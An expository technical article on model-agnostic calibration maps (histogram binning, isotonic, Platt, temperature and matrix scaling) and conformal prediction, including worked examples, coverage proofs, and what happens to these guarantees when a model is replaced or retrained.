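# Model-agnostic calibration and uncertainty methods, and how they hold up when models change

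## Calibration, coverage and what it means not to depend on the model

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, to one of several classes. Most classifiers also output a probability for each class, and people and programs act on those probabilities. Often the probabilities are systematically wrong. For example, a model may be right only 80% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 95%. Model-agnostic methods correct the stated uncertainty, or bound the error, using only the model's inputs and outputs and a set of labelled examples. They can therefore be applied to a model whose inner workings the user cannot see and to any model that replaces it, although the term "model-agnostic" does not make clear what carries over from one model to the next.

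### Calibration and its measurement

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) set the standard definition for neural networks, under which about 80 of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct, and the same should hold at every other confidence level. Confidence here means the probability the model gives its top-ranked class. A stricter definition requires the probabilities of all the classes to match the frequencies. The two definitions are equivalent when there are two classes, but with more than two a model can meet the weaker one and fail the stricter.

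Calibration is useful in practice because it makes simple decision rules correct. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, give the example of a false alarm that costs four times as much as a missed case. The best rule is to raise the alarm only when the probability exceeds 0.8. If the costs change, the new threshold can be calculated from them without changing the model. With a badly calibrated model, someone has to search for a new threshold each time.

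The idea is older than machine learning and comes from weather forecasting. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table from 1920 in which a forecaster named Hallenbeck compared 123 forecasts of rain with what followed. Here are the same forecasts in five ranges, on the assumption that each forecast lay in the middle of its original ten-point range (the gaps come from unrounded figures):

| Forecast chance of rain | Forecasts | Average forecast | Followed by rain | Share with rain | Gap in points |
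|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | 2 | 90.0% | 2 | 100.0% | 10.0 |
| 60–79% | 22 | 68.2% | 17 | 77.3% | 9.1 |
| 40–59% | 28 | 49.6% | 16 | 57.1% | 7.5 |
| 20–39% | 49 | 28.7% | 13 | 26.5% | 2.1 |
| 0–19% | 22 | 15.0% | 4 | 18.2% | 3.2 |

Hallenbeck's forecasts were fairly well calibrated, though the higher ones were too cautious. The expected calibration error (ECE) turns the last column into a single number by weighting each gap by the number of forecasts in its row:

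ECE = Σ (forecasts in the bin ÷ all forecasts) × |observed frequency − average forecast|

For this table, it is 4.9 percentage points, or 0.049. For a classifier with many classes, the usual version groups predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy.

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. If we sort the same 123 forecasts into just two ranges, split at 50%, the ECE falls to 3.2 points even though the forecasts haven't changed, because those between 20% and 39%, which are slightly too high, cancel against ones on either side that are too low. Researchers have proposed many estimators that avoid bins or choose them more carefully, but according to *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of calibration methods, the field has not accepted any of them as satisfactory.

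A worse problem, which better bins would not solve, is that a useless forecaster can have an ECE of zero. Rain followed 52 of the 123 forecasts, or 42%, so a forecaster who announced 42% every day would have had an ECE of zero. Berta and colleagues point out that always predicting the overall rate is the easiest way to calibrate any classifier.

Proper scores can show that a constant forecast is worse than a more informative one. A proper score is a measure of probability forecasts whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. Two are common. The Brier score, for a yes-or-no event, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none). Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Lower is better for both. If we set each forecast in the table to its row's average, the Brier score is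 0.195, compared with 0.244 for the constant forecast of 42%.

A proper score splits into two parts. Calibration error is the part that would disappear if each stated probability were replaced by the frequency observed in its group, and refinement error is the rest. The forecasts in the table have a calibration error of 0.003 and a refinement error of 0.191, while the constant forecast has a calibration error of zero and a refinement error of 0.244. Recalibration would have improved the 1920 forecasts very little, because nearly all of their loss came from days that looked alike to the forecaster but turned out differently.

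This matters for every method that uses only a model's outputs. Berta and colleagues note that a correction applied to a model's probabilities can never lower the refinement error, and can raise it by giving the same probabilities to cases that had different ones. In a worked example by Silva Filho and colleagues, with three classes and ten cases, the Brier score (now summed over the classes) is 0.71, of which 0.19 is calibration error and 0.52 is refinement error. Even a perfect model would score 0.45 on these cases, because their outcomes are partly random. The remaining 0.07 of refinement error arises because the model gave identical outputs to two groups of inputs whose true probabilities differ, and only a better model can remove it.

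### Coverage

Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty as a set of possible answers, or as an interval when the answer is a number. The user chooses in advance how often the set should contain the truth, and coverage is the share of cases in which it does. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) illustrates this with photographs of fox squirrels, from easy to hard, each with its prediction set. Sets grow when the model is uncertain or the picture is intrinsically hard, so their size is a measure of uncertainty.

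A probability of 0.7 for "fox squirrel" describes one label for one photograph, or at least for all photographs that receive that output. The 90% attached to a prediction set describes the procedure, averaged over many photographs and over the draw of the labelled examples, so it does not mean that a particular set has a 90% chance of being right. But the average can be guaranteed by proof for any model, as long as the new case comes from the same source as the examples. With 500 labelled examples and a target of 90%, the probability that the set contains the true label lies between 90% and about 90.2%.

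Like calibration, coverage can be perfect even when the predictions are useless. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that if the model's outputs are random noise, the sets will be random collections of labels, just large enough to contain the true label at the guaranteed rate. The guarantee doesn't limit the size of the sets, so whether they are small enough to be useful depends on the model.

Both approaches depend on a calibration set, meaning labelled examples kept out of training. *Probability calibration*, from the Python library scikit-learn, explains that fitting the correction on the examples that trained the classifier would introduce bias. A model is usually more accurate on cases it has trained on, so its errors on those cases are a poor guide to its errors on new ones.

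Both also assume that the calibration examples resemble the cases to come. In conformal prediction, the precise assumption is exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration and test examples would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy it. Distribution shift, a difference between the data a method was fitted on and the data it is used on, generally breaks it. A hospital that begins to admit older patients has a distribution shift even if its model stays the same. Replacing the model is a different kind of change, because every output is new even though the patients may be the same. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) note in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that a correction that works well on familiar data can leave a model confidently wrong after a shift.

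### Where a correction can enter

Model-agnostic methods all work on a finished model. Developers can also intervene before the model is finished, and which they choose depends largely on what they have access to.

*Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) lists scarce, noisy and imbalanced training data among the causes of bad calibration. Remedies include mixup, which trains on blends of two examples and of their labels; rebalancing, which gives rare classes more weight; and label smoothing, which replaces a label of 1 with something like 0.9. All three require the training set and the means to retrain the model.

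Developers can also improve calibration during training. Guo and colleagues found that calibration kept improving as they increased weight decay (a penalty on large weights), well past the point that was best for accuracy. Another option is to change the loss, the quantity that training minimises. In Wang's example, a classifier trained with a loss that discourages overconfidence is much better calibrated than another version with nearly the same accuracy (83.4% versus 83.8%). Developers can also train several networks and average them, though this takes more computation. All of these methods require control of the training run and the weights.

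After training, the model's outputs are enough, but they come in several forms. The most informative are logits, the raw scores that a classifier gives the classes before turning them into probabilities. Many models do not expose logits, so Berta and colleagues fitted every method in their benchmark on probabilities. Where they also had logits, using probabilities instead never did significantly worse. A service that returns only text is harder to work with, because the user must first get a number from it, for example by asking for a stated confidence or by counting how often repeated answers agree. Conformal prediction can use such a number, since its score may be any function of the input and the proposed answer, but a poor number will make the prediction sets large.

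A company that rents its model from a supplier can usually apply only post-hoc corrections, which explains much of the interest in them, whether or not they work better than changes to training. They are also the only corrections a user can repeat as soon as the supplier changes the model.

### Three senses of outlasting a model

The term "model-agnostic" can imply that a correction will still work after the model changes. That idea combines three claims, which need different evidence.

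The weakest claim is that the procedure still runs when the model changes. The same code takes the new model's outputs and the same labelled examples and produces a new correction. This is close to true by definition, unless the new model returns less than the old one did, such as text instead of probabilities. But the new correction may not help. Silva Filho and colleagues observe that the logistic curve, a standard correction, will spoil the calibration of a classifier that was already calibrated.

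The coverage proof for conformal prediction applies to any model, but the guarantee for a given model depends on the scores that model gave to the calibration examples. When the model is replaced, those scores have to be computed again. The new model must also not have trained on the calibration examples, which is easy to overlook if a company adds last year's labelled data to this year's training set.

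A model that never stops changing is harder still to calibrate, because it has no finished version. In *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training*, Cheng, Liang and Barber (2026) score each new observation with the current model before training on it. They prove that a procedure aimed at 90% coverage then achieves at least 80%, however the model changes, even if a developer replaces it with a new one. The data must still be exchangeable, and each version of the model may depend only on past observations. Under further assumptions about the stability of training, the guaranteed coverage rises towards 90%. Part of a coverage guarantee can therefore hold when a model keeps changing, but in this case it required a new procedure and a new proof.

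The coverage theorem does not support the strongest claim, that the fitted numbers carry over to a new model without recalibration. Suppose the old model gave the true class a probability above 0.2 in 90% of cases, so the prediction sets include every class above 0.2. If the new model is more accurate but puts nearly all its probability on one class, the true class may fall below 0.2 in more than 10% of cases, and prediction sets that use the old threshold will then miss it too often. Whether this happens with real models is an empirical question.

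If the fitted numbers do not carry over to a new model, refitting them for an ordinary classifier takes little work. The labels belong to the inputs, so the user can run the new model on the same few hundred examples and fit again. Refitting takes more work when the label is a judgement on the model's own output, such as whether a written answer is correct, because the new model writes new answers and someone has to grade them. The proofs, experiments and deployed systems in the later sections test each of the three claims separately, and success on one is weak evidence for the next.

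### From support vector machines to deep networks

Early calibration procedures were applied to new kinds of models, where the errors they had to correct were different. Platt (1999) worked with support vector machines, classifiers that output a distance from a boundary rather than a probability. He left the trained machine unchanged and fitted an S-shaped curve to convert its outputs into probabilities. The alternative of training a related classifier to produce probabilities directly lost the sparseness that made support vector machines efficient.

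Two years later Zadrozny and Elkan, in *Obtaining Calibrated Probability Estimates from Decision Trees and Naive Bayesian Classifiers*, compared ten methods on data from a 1998 data-mining contest. Binning, which replaces each output with the frequency observed among similar outputs, greatly improved naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats features as independent. For decision trees they recommended smoothing and a new pruning method, so the method that used only the outputs was not the best for every classifier. In 2002 they applied isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function and works with any classifier that can rank cases.

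Conformal prediction developed separately. Angelopoulos and Bates trace it to work by Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik between 1996 and 1999. The original form refits the model for every candidate answer, so the user must be able to train it. The split version, developed with Harris Papadopoulos and Kostas Proedrou in 2002, needs only a trained model and a calibration set. It is now the most widely used form. Glenn Shafer coined the name "conformal prediction" in 2003.

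Different models err in different directions. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) found that boosted trees push probabilities away from 0 and 1 and that naive Bayes pushes them towards 0 and 1, while neural networks needed no correction. Guo and colleagues (2017) found that this was no longer true of newer neural networks. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the average confidence of an older five-layer network closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its confidence was far too high. A correction fitted on the older network would have changed almost nothing, so applying it to the newer one would have left the overconfidence in place. Guo and colleagues recommended temperature scaling for the newer networks, a version of Platt's method with a single number to fit.

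## Conformal prediction: the proof that coverage holds for any model

Split conformal prediction covers the true answer at the chosen rate with any trained model, however inaccurate, and with any number of calibration examples. The proof is short and relies on the fact that if 100 numbers are equally likely to come in any order, the last one has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest.

### The procedure

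The user starts with a trained model, n calibration examples and a tolerated error rate α, which is 0.1 for 90% coverage. The user also chooses a score s(x, y), a function of an input x and a possible answer y that is higher when the answer fits the model's output badly. For a classifier, a simple score is one minus the probability that the model gives to class y. Four steps follow:

1. Score each calibration example with its true answer.
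2. Calculate k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
3. Take the k-th smallest calibration score as the threshold q.
4. For a new input, score every possible answer and keep each one that scores q or lower.

With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.80, the prediction set for a new photograph includes every class with a probability of at least 0.20. If the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, the set contains the first two.

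### The rank argument

If we knew the new photograph's true class, we could score it too and have 100 scores. The prediction set contains the true class exactly when the new score is no higher than q. We assume for now that no two scores are equal, and rank all 100 from smallest to largest. If the new score ranks 90 or lower, at most 89 calibration scores are below it, so q is above it and the set contains the true class. If it ranks 91 or higher, at least 90 calibration scores are below it, including q, so the set misses the true class. When every rank is equally likely, the probability of coverage is therefore 90/100.

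For any n, the same argument gives a probability of k/(n + 1). *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) derives this formula for scores without ties. Because k is rounded up, the probability is at least 1 − α and exceeds 1 − α by less than 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise the coverage. The "+ 1" in the formula for k accounts for the new example. With 100 calibration examples, the 90th smallest score would cover only 90/101 of new cases, or 89.1%, so k is 91.

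The proof uses the model only through the score function s, so it doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, design or training. But for the ranks to be equally likely, the same fixed function must score all 100 examples, and the examples must be exchangeable.

Examples are exchangeable if every ordering of them has the same joint probability. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that this is a weaker condition than independent draws from one distribution. If a hospital draws 100 records at random from its archive without replacement, the records are not independent, because each draw changes what is left, but every order is equally likely. According to *Robust Validation* (2020), the coverage guarantee fails even if only the distribution of the inputs changes. Weighted and online versions of conformal prediction handle some of these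 changes.

The proof also fails if the model has trained on the calibration examples, even if the data never change. The score function then depends on the 99 calibration examples but not on the new one, and it usually gives the calibration examples lower scores. For example, a model that has memorised all 99 answers scores each of them near zero, so the threshold is also near zero. The sets then contain only classes the model is almost certain of, however often it is wrong on new cases. Full conformal prediction, the original form of the method, restores the symmetry by training on the new example as well.

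### How many calibration examples

Since the 90% is an average over calibration sets too, the threshold from the one set that a user has may give a coverage above or below 90%. Without ties, that coverage behaves like the 90th smallest of 99 random numbers between 0 and 1, whatever the model and the data. Angelopoulos and Bates give its distribution, which for n = 99 and α = 0.1 is a bell-like curve called Beta(90, 10). It has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The same formula gives the spread for other sizes at a 90% target:

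| Calibration examples | Threshold | Standard deviation of coverage | Range for the middle 90% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9th smallest score | 9.0 points | 72% to 99% |
| 99 | 90th smallest | 3.0 points | 85% to 94% |
| 999 | 900th smallest | 0.9 points | 88% to 92% |
| 9,999 | 9,000th smallest | 0.3 points | 89.5% to 90.5% |

The spread shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many labels. Angelopoulos and Bates consider about 1,000 examples enough for most purposes.

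Checking coverage on a finite number of new cases adds further noise. Marques shows that the observed coverage also follows a distribution that does not depend on the model. With 99 calibration examples and 100 test cases, its standard deviation is about 4.2 points, so a user who sees 85% coverage in such a check has little reason to suspect a fault.

The calibration set also has a minimum size, because k cannot be larger than n if the threshold is to be one of the scores. For a 95% target with 18 examples, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but there are only 18 scores. The procedure must then set the threshold to infinity and return every possible answer. With 19 examples, k is exactly 19 and the threshold is the largest score. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the general minimum is ⌈(1 − α)/α⌉, so a 90%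 target needs at least 9 examples and a 99% target at least 99. The minimum is a poor choice in practice because, with 19 examples and a 95% target, one calibration set in 20 gives a true coverage below about 85%.

### Scores for classes and for intervals

Three scores are common for classification. The simplest is one minus the probability the classifier assigns to the true class. If a classifier gives a photograph's possible classes probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the true class is the one with 0.15, the score is 0.85. Angelopoulos and Bates note that this score gives the smallest prediction sets on average, but that the sets tend to contain the true class too rarely for hard groups of cases and too often for easy ones.

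Adaptive prediction sets (APS) use the probabilities of the other classes too. The score is the sum of the probabilities from the most probable class down to the class in question, here 0.50 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.95. To build a set, the procedure adds classes in the same order until the running total reaches the threshold, so the set is larger when the model spreads its probability over more classes. Many versions multiply the last term by a random number between 0 and 1, which breaks ties and brings coverage closer to the target.

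APS sets can become large if a classifier gives small probabilities to hundreds of classes. Regularised adaptive prediction sets (RAPS) add a penalty to a class's score for each place it falls beyond a chosen rank in the list. *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2024) uses this form of the score. The true class in the example is in third place, so with a penalty of 0.1 per place after the first, it scores 0.95 + 0.2 = 1.15. The penalty raises the scores of classes far down the list much more, so fewer of them enter the sets.

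When the answer is a number, the simplest score is the absolute error |y − f(x)|, where f(x) is the model's prediction. This score gives every case an interval of the same width, even if some cases are much harder to predict than others. A normalised residual divides the error by u(x), an estimate of its likely size, and the interval becomes f(x) ± q·u(x). If a model predicts a hospital stay of 6 days with a likely error of 2, and q is 1.5, the interval runs from 3 to 9 days.

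Conformalised quantile regression starts with a model that predicts a low and a high quantile, such as the 5th and 95th percentiles. The score is the distance from the true value to the nearer of these two limits, positive if the value falls outside them and negative if it falls inside. The procedure then moves both limits outwards by q, or inwards if q is negative. Angelopoulos and Bates usually prefer this method to normalised residuals, because an estimate of the likely error need not be proportional to the quantiles an interval needs.

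These choices affect the size of the sets but not the proof. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the score the most important decision in applying the method. The model also affects set size, and Fillioux and colleagues found that more accurate image models tended to give smaller sets. Even with a better score, coverage is guaranteed only on average, not at the target rate for each kind of case (conditional coverage).

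### Replacing the model

Suppose a company has calibrated a classifier on 99 labelled photographs and found a threshold of 0.80. It then buys a new classifier that has never trained on those photographs. The company runs it on the same photographs and sorts the new scores. The 90th smallest, 0.93, becomes the new threshold, so the prediction sets now include every class with a probability of at least 0.07. The 90% coverage guarantee holds again, because the rank argument applies to the new score function just as it did to the old one.

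If the company keeps the old threshold instead, the rank argument no longer applies. The calibration scores came from the old classifier and the score of each new photograph comes from the new one, so the ranks need not be equally likely. If only 84 of the 99 photographs score 0.80 or less with the new classifier, coverage will probably be near 85%, a drop that the theorem does not predict.

An old threshold can also make a new model's intervals wider than necessary. Suppose a model predicts the length of hospital stays to within 10 days in 90% of cases, and its replacement halves every error. Intervals of ±10 days would still cover at least 90% of stays, but ±5 days would be enough. An old threshold stays valid if the new model never gives the true answer a higher score than the old model did. To check this, the company has to score labelled examples with the new model, and it can use those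 scores to calculate the correct threshold.

Rescoring fails if the new model has trained on some of the calibration examples. Yang and colleagues calculate the worst case for a series of decisions in which each stage may refit its score on earlier calibration data, and the same arithmetic applies to a single model. Suppose the new model trained on 50 of the 99 photographs. In the worst case, those 50 have the lowest scores, so the 90th smallest score overall is only the 40th smallest among the 49 it didn't train on, and coverage is 40/50, or 80%. Using the 95th smallest score as the threshold would restore coverage to 45/50, or 90%. If the model trained on all 99, no finite threshold guarantees coverage in the worst case.

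### Choosing among models on the same examples

The same calibration set can serve many models, provided that nobody used it to train or select them. Each model then has the full coverage guarantee on average, although an unlucky set is likely to shift coverage in the same direction for all of them. The guarantee may not hold if someone uses the calibration results to choose a model.

Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, consider a user who calibrates many models on the same examples and keeps the one with the smallest prediction sets. Its sets are small partly by luck, because its threshold happens to be low on those examples. The new case had no part in the choice, so its score tends to be higher than the calibration scores. In one simulation with 100 calibration examples and a 90% target, coverage was 89% when the user chose between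 two models and 80% when the user chose among 1,600. With 200 models, increasing the number of calibration examples from 50 to 600 raised coverage from 79% to 88%.

They also tested several remedies on real data about protein structures, with 400 models and 500 calibration examples:

| Procedure | Coverage | Average width of intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and calibrate on the same examples | 88.1% | 13.56 |
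| The same, with a stricter target to allow for the choice | 99.2% | 19.76 |
| Choose on one part, calibrate on the other | 90.2% | 14.44 |
| The method of Liang and colleagues | 89.9% | 14.18 |

The method avoids splitting the calibration set. For each possible answer, it adds the new case with that answer to the calibration examples, picks the model that gives the smallest sets on the enlarged data, and checks whether the answer's score passes with that model. Because the new case now affects the choice of model in the same way as every other case, the rank argument holds again. On the protein data, the intervals were only slightly wider than those of the best single model, which had a width of 14.01.

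Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction*, found that the loss from uncorrected reuse was negligible when the same data were used to tune simple parameters and to calibrate. They found that the loss grew with the complexity of what was tuned and was smaller with larger calibration sets, and they proved an upper bound that follows the same pattern. A company therefore risks little by comparing its current model with one replacement, but if it searches through hundreds of versions, it should keep separate examples for the search or use a correction.

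Reuse is harder to notice when the calibration labels enter the score itself. For example, some methods adjust a classifier's probabilities to the frequency of each class, which might be counted from the calibration set. *Calibration Count Reuse* (Chopra, 2026) shows that this can break the coverage guarantee. Each calibration example adds one to the count of its own class, while the new example adds nothing. If a higher count makes a class look more plausible, the calibration examples have an advantage over the new one, and the threshold comes out too low. The guarantee still holds if a higher count makes a class look less plausible.

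Chopra tested an invalid adjustment with three image models on three datasets, with a coverage target of 90%. With an average of two calibration examples per class, coverage was between 87.0% and 89.1%. With 20 per class it was about 89.7%, too close to the target for the test to detect a shortfall. These losses are modest, but the method doesn't limit them. In an artificial problem with 20 classes, 200 calibration examples and a classifier that is always right, the same kind of adjustment gives sets that contain the true class less than 0.3% of the time.

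In *When Can We Reuse a Calibration Set for Multiple Conformal Predictions?*, Balinsky and Balinsky (2025) address a problem that arises even with a single model. One calibration set serves many predictions, so an unrepresentative set affects them all. They set the threshold from the average calibration score plus a margin for error, rather than from ranks, using the fact that a non-negative quantity rarely exceeds its average many times over. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, 5,000 calibration images gave an average score of 0.158. With a margin of 0.02 and a target of 80% coverage, the threshold is (0.158 + 0.02)/0.2 = 0.89, and they can be about 98% confident that it covers at least 80% of future images.

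This is a weak result, since the network's top answer alone was right for 86% of the test images. The usual threshold does better. With 5,000 calibration examples and a target of 90%, the Beta formula gives a true coverage above 89% for about 99% of calibration sets. One large calibration set is therefore enough for any number of predictions from a fixed model, as long as the data do not change.

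### Conformal risk control

A prediction set either contains the true answer or misses it, but many errors are a matter of degree. For example, a program that marks possible tumours on a scan may miss a few pixels of a tumour or all of it. Conformal risk control keeps the average loss, here the share of tumour pixels missed, at or below a chosen α.

The method needs a setting λ that makes the output more cautious as it rises, for example by marking more pixels. The loss must lie between 0 and 1 and must never increase with λ. The user calculates the average loss on the n calibration examples for each λ and takes the smallest λ for which it is at most

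α − (1 − α)/n.

With 99 scans and α = 0.1, this limit is 9/99, or 9.1%. It is slightly below 10% to allow for the worst result on the new scan. If the program missed the whole tumour there, the loss would be 1, and the average over all 100 scans would still be at most (9 + 1)/100 = 10%. The chosen λ is therefore at least as cautious as the one someone would choose if they could see all 100 scans and wanted to keep the average loss at 10%. That ideal λ treats the 100 scans alike, so its expected loss on the new scan is at most 10%, and the chosen λ's expected loss can be no higher.

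Angelopoulos and colleagues use this argument to give another proof of ordinary coverage. If the loss is 1 for a missed answer and 0 otherwise, a limit of 9/99 allows up to nine misses among the 99 calibration examples. The smallest threshold that meets this limit is the 90th smallest score.

The guarantee is again an average, so a program that missed the whole tumour in one scan out of ten and nothing in the others would meet a 10% limit. The method also does not apply directly to losses that can rise with λ, such as the share of marked pixels that are healthy. For these, Angelopoulos and Bates describe Learn then Test, a procedure that uses hypothesis tests to check possible settings.

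When the hospital replaces the program, the guarantee no longer holds for the old λ, because the new program may mark many more or many fewer pixels at the same setting. The hospital has to recalculate the losses, but it can reuse the labelled scans.

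## Calibration maps: how model outputs are corrected after training

A calibration map is a function, fitted on the calibration set, that takes a model's output for a new case and returns a corrected probability. For example, it might turn every 0.9 into 0.7. Conformal prediction, by contrast, leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and builds prediction sets from them. Families of calibration maps differ mainly in how many parameters they fit and what shapes the correction can take.

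### Maps for two classes

With two classes, the model gives one probability, p, that the answer is "yes". Its logit is z = log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.5 and about 2.2 when p is 0.9. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a logit back into a probability.

Histogram binning sorts the calibration examples into M bins by their output and replaces every output in a bin with the share of "yes" answers in that bin. These shares minimise the squared error (the Brier score) within the bins. The bins can hold equal numbers of examples or have equal widths, which may leave some bins almost empty.

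Isotonic regression also minimises squared error with a step function, but it finds the steps from the data and requires that the function never fall. Suppose five examples have outputs of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and the answers are no, yes, no, yes and yes. The second and third answers would make the function fall, so the algorithm pools them and gives both examples the average. The fitted values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Fitted values of 0 and 1 are risky because a single example with the opposite answer makes the log loss infinite. A variant called centred isotonic regression places each pooled average at the middle of its block and draws straight lines between the blocks, so an output of 0.35 becomes 0.25.

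Venn-Abers prediction fits isotonic regression twice for each new case, once with the case added as a "no" and once with it added as a "yes". With the five examples above and a new output of 0.5, the two fits give p₀ = 1/3 and p₁ = 2/3. If the examples are exchangeable, the number from the fit that used the true label is calibrated, by much the same symmetry argument that justifies full conformal prediction. The user doesn't know which number that is, but the gap between them shows how much a single label matters. A common way to merge them is p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁), here 0.5, but the calibration guarantee does not cover the merged number.

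Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, by minimising log loss, and returns σ(az + b), where z is the model's logit. A value of a below 1 pulls probabilities towards 0.5, and b moves all the logits up or down together. Some software, including scikit-learn, applies the curve to the probability p instead of z. Berta and colleagues tested both versions for *CalArena* and consider logits the more natural choice. With logits, a = 1 and b = 0 leave every probability unchanged. No curve of the form σ(ap + b) can do this, so Platt scaling applied to p can make an already calibrated model worse.

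Beta calibration adds a third parameter and returns σ(a log p − b log(1 − p) + c), again fitted by minimizing log loss. The first term dominates near p = 0 and the second near p = 1, so the map can correct the two ends by different amounts. If a = b, it reduces to Platt scaling on logits.

Each of these formulas is exact only for particular data. Platt scaling is exact if the logits in the two classes follow bell curves of the same width. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) shows that curves of different widths also require a term in z². The true log-odds are the difference between two quadratic functions, whose squared terms cancel only when the widths are equal. Quadratic scaling includes the z² term, so it fits three numbers.

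Spline methods fit a smooth curve to the calibration examples rather than a fixed formula. They minimise log loss or squared error plus a penalty on curvature, and a larger penalty makes the curve follow the data less closely. Another version fits the spline to the running total of "yes" answers, which is less noisy than the answers themselves, and uses the spline's slope as the corrected probability.

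### Temperature scaling

A classifier with K classes produces K logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities: class k gets exp(z_k) divided by the sum of the exponentials over all classes. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T first:

q_k = exp(z_k/T) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

For the logits (4, 1, 0), a temperature of T = 1 leaves the logits unchanged. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. At T = 2, the logits become (2, 0.5, 0) and the probabilities are about 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. At T = 0.5, the probability of the first class is about 0.997.

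Suppose the classifier gives these logits to 1,000 photographs. If its top answer is right for only about 740 of them, its confidence of 0.94 was too high, and T = 2 corrects it. If its top answer is right for 997, its confidence was too low, and it needs T = 0.5. As T grows, the probability of every class approaches 1/K, and as T shrinks towards zero, the probability of the top class approaches 1.

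The fit chooses the T that minimises the average log loss on the calibration set. Written in terms of 1/T, this loss is convex, so a simple search finds the best value in a fraction of a second. At that value the derivative is zero, which means that

average of z_true = average of Σ_k q_k z_k,

where z_true is the logit of the correct class. The left side is the average logit that the correct classes received, and the right side is what that average would be if the corrected probabilities were true. This is a single condition on the whole calibration set. Temperature scaling can satisfy it and still leave a model overconfident at some levels and underconfident at others.

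The method also works with probabilities instead of logits, because their logarithms differ from the logits only by a constant that is the same for every class and cancels in the softmax. If the model is right on every calibration example, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero. Berta and colleagues' software smooths the labels slightly to prevent this.

Several methods extend temperature scaling to make it more flexible. Ensemble temperature scaling takes a weighted average of the corrected probabilities, the original ones and the uniform probability 1/K, with fitted weights. Parameterised temperature scaling uses a small neural network to choose T for each input based on its logits. *Invertible Logits Transformation for Accuracy-Preserving Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (Zhao, Zhan and Shen, 2026) passes each logit through one learned curve shared by all classes, so the amount of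 stretching can depend on the size of the logit. *Extending Temperature Scaling with Homogenizing Maps* (Qian, Liang and Adams, 2025) searches a wider class of functions that, like a temperature above 1, make predictions more uncertain.

### Vector and matrix scaling

A single temperature can't correct a model that is overconfident about cats and underconfident about dogs. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and shift, so the logit z_k becomes a_k z_k + b_k. Matrix scaling replaces the whole vector of logits z with Wz + b, where W is a K × K matrix, so the logit for "dog" can also affect the corrected probability of "wolf". Both minimise log loss. The number of fitted values rises quickly:

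| Classes | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 110 |
| 100 | 1 | 200 | 10,100 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1,001,000 |

Calibration sets are usually much too small for matrix scaling. When Guo and colleagues fitted it to 5,000 images for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, the ECE rose from 16.5% to 25.5%, while temperature scaling lowered it to 1.3%. Vector scaling did almost the same as a single temperature because its fitted multipliers were nearly equal. Vector scaling can also overfit. Zhao and colleagues fitted it to 500 images from ImageNet, a photograph dataset with 1,000 classes, and measured an ECE of 43%, against about 13% with no correction.

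Regularisation, a penalty on large fitted values, makes the bigger models usable. Dirichlet calibration applies the matrix formula to the logarithms of the probabilities and penalises the shifts and the off-diagonal entries of W, which link one class to another. Structured matrix scaling, the method of Berta and colleagues, starts with temperature scaling and then penalises every departure from it. The class multipliers, the off-diagonal entries and the shifts have separate penalties, each with a weight of the form

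λ × (numbers in the group)^ρ ÷ (calibration examples)^τ.

With λ, ρ and τ all set to 1, ten classes and 1,000 examples, the penalty weight is 0.01 for the ten multipliers and 0.09 for the 90 off-diagonal entries. With 10,000 examples, both weights are a tenth as large. The map therefore stays close to temperature scaling when there are few labels and approaches full matrix scaling as the number grows. Temperature scaling comes first because a confident model has large logits, so the same change in W would affect its probabilities much more than a less confident model's. Once the logits are on a common scale, the same default penalties can work for different models, which helps when a user has to refit the map for a replacement model.

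### Which maps can change the predicted class

Temperature scaling divides all logits by the same positive number, which keeps their order, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change. The three extensions, which use weights, a separate T for each input and one learned curve respectively, also keep the order, provided the curve always rises. Zhao and colleagues encourage this during fitting by training a second network to undo the curve, because a continuous function that can be undone must always rise or always fall. This doesn't guarantee a rising curve, but accuracy was unchanged in all their experiments.

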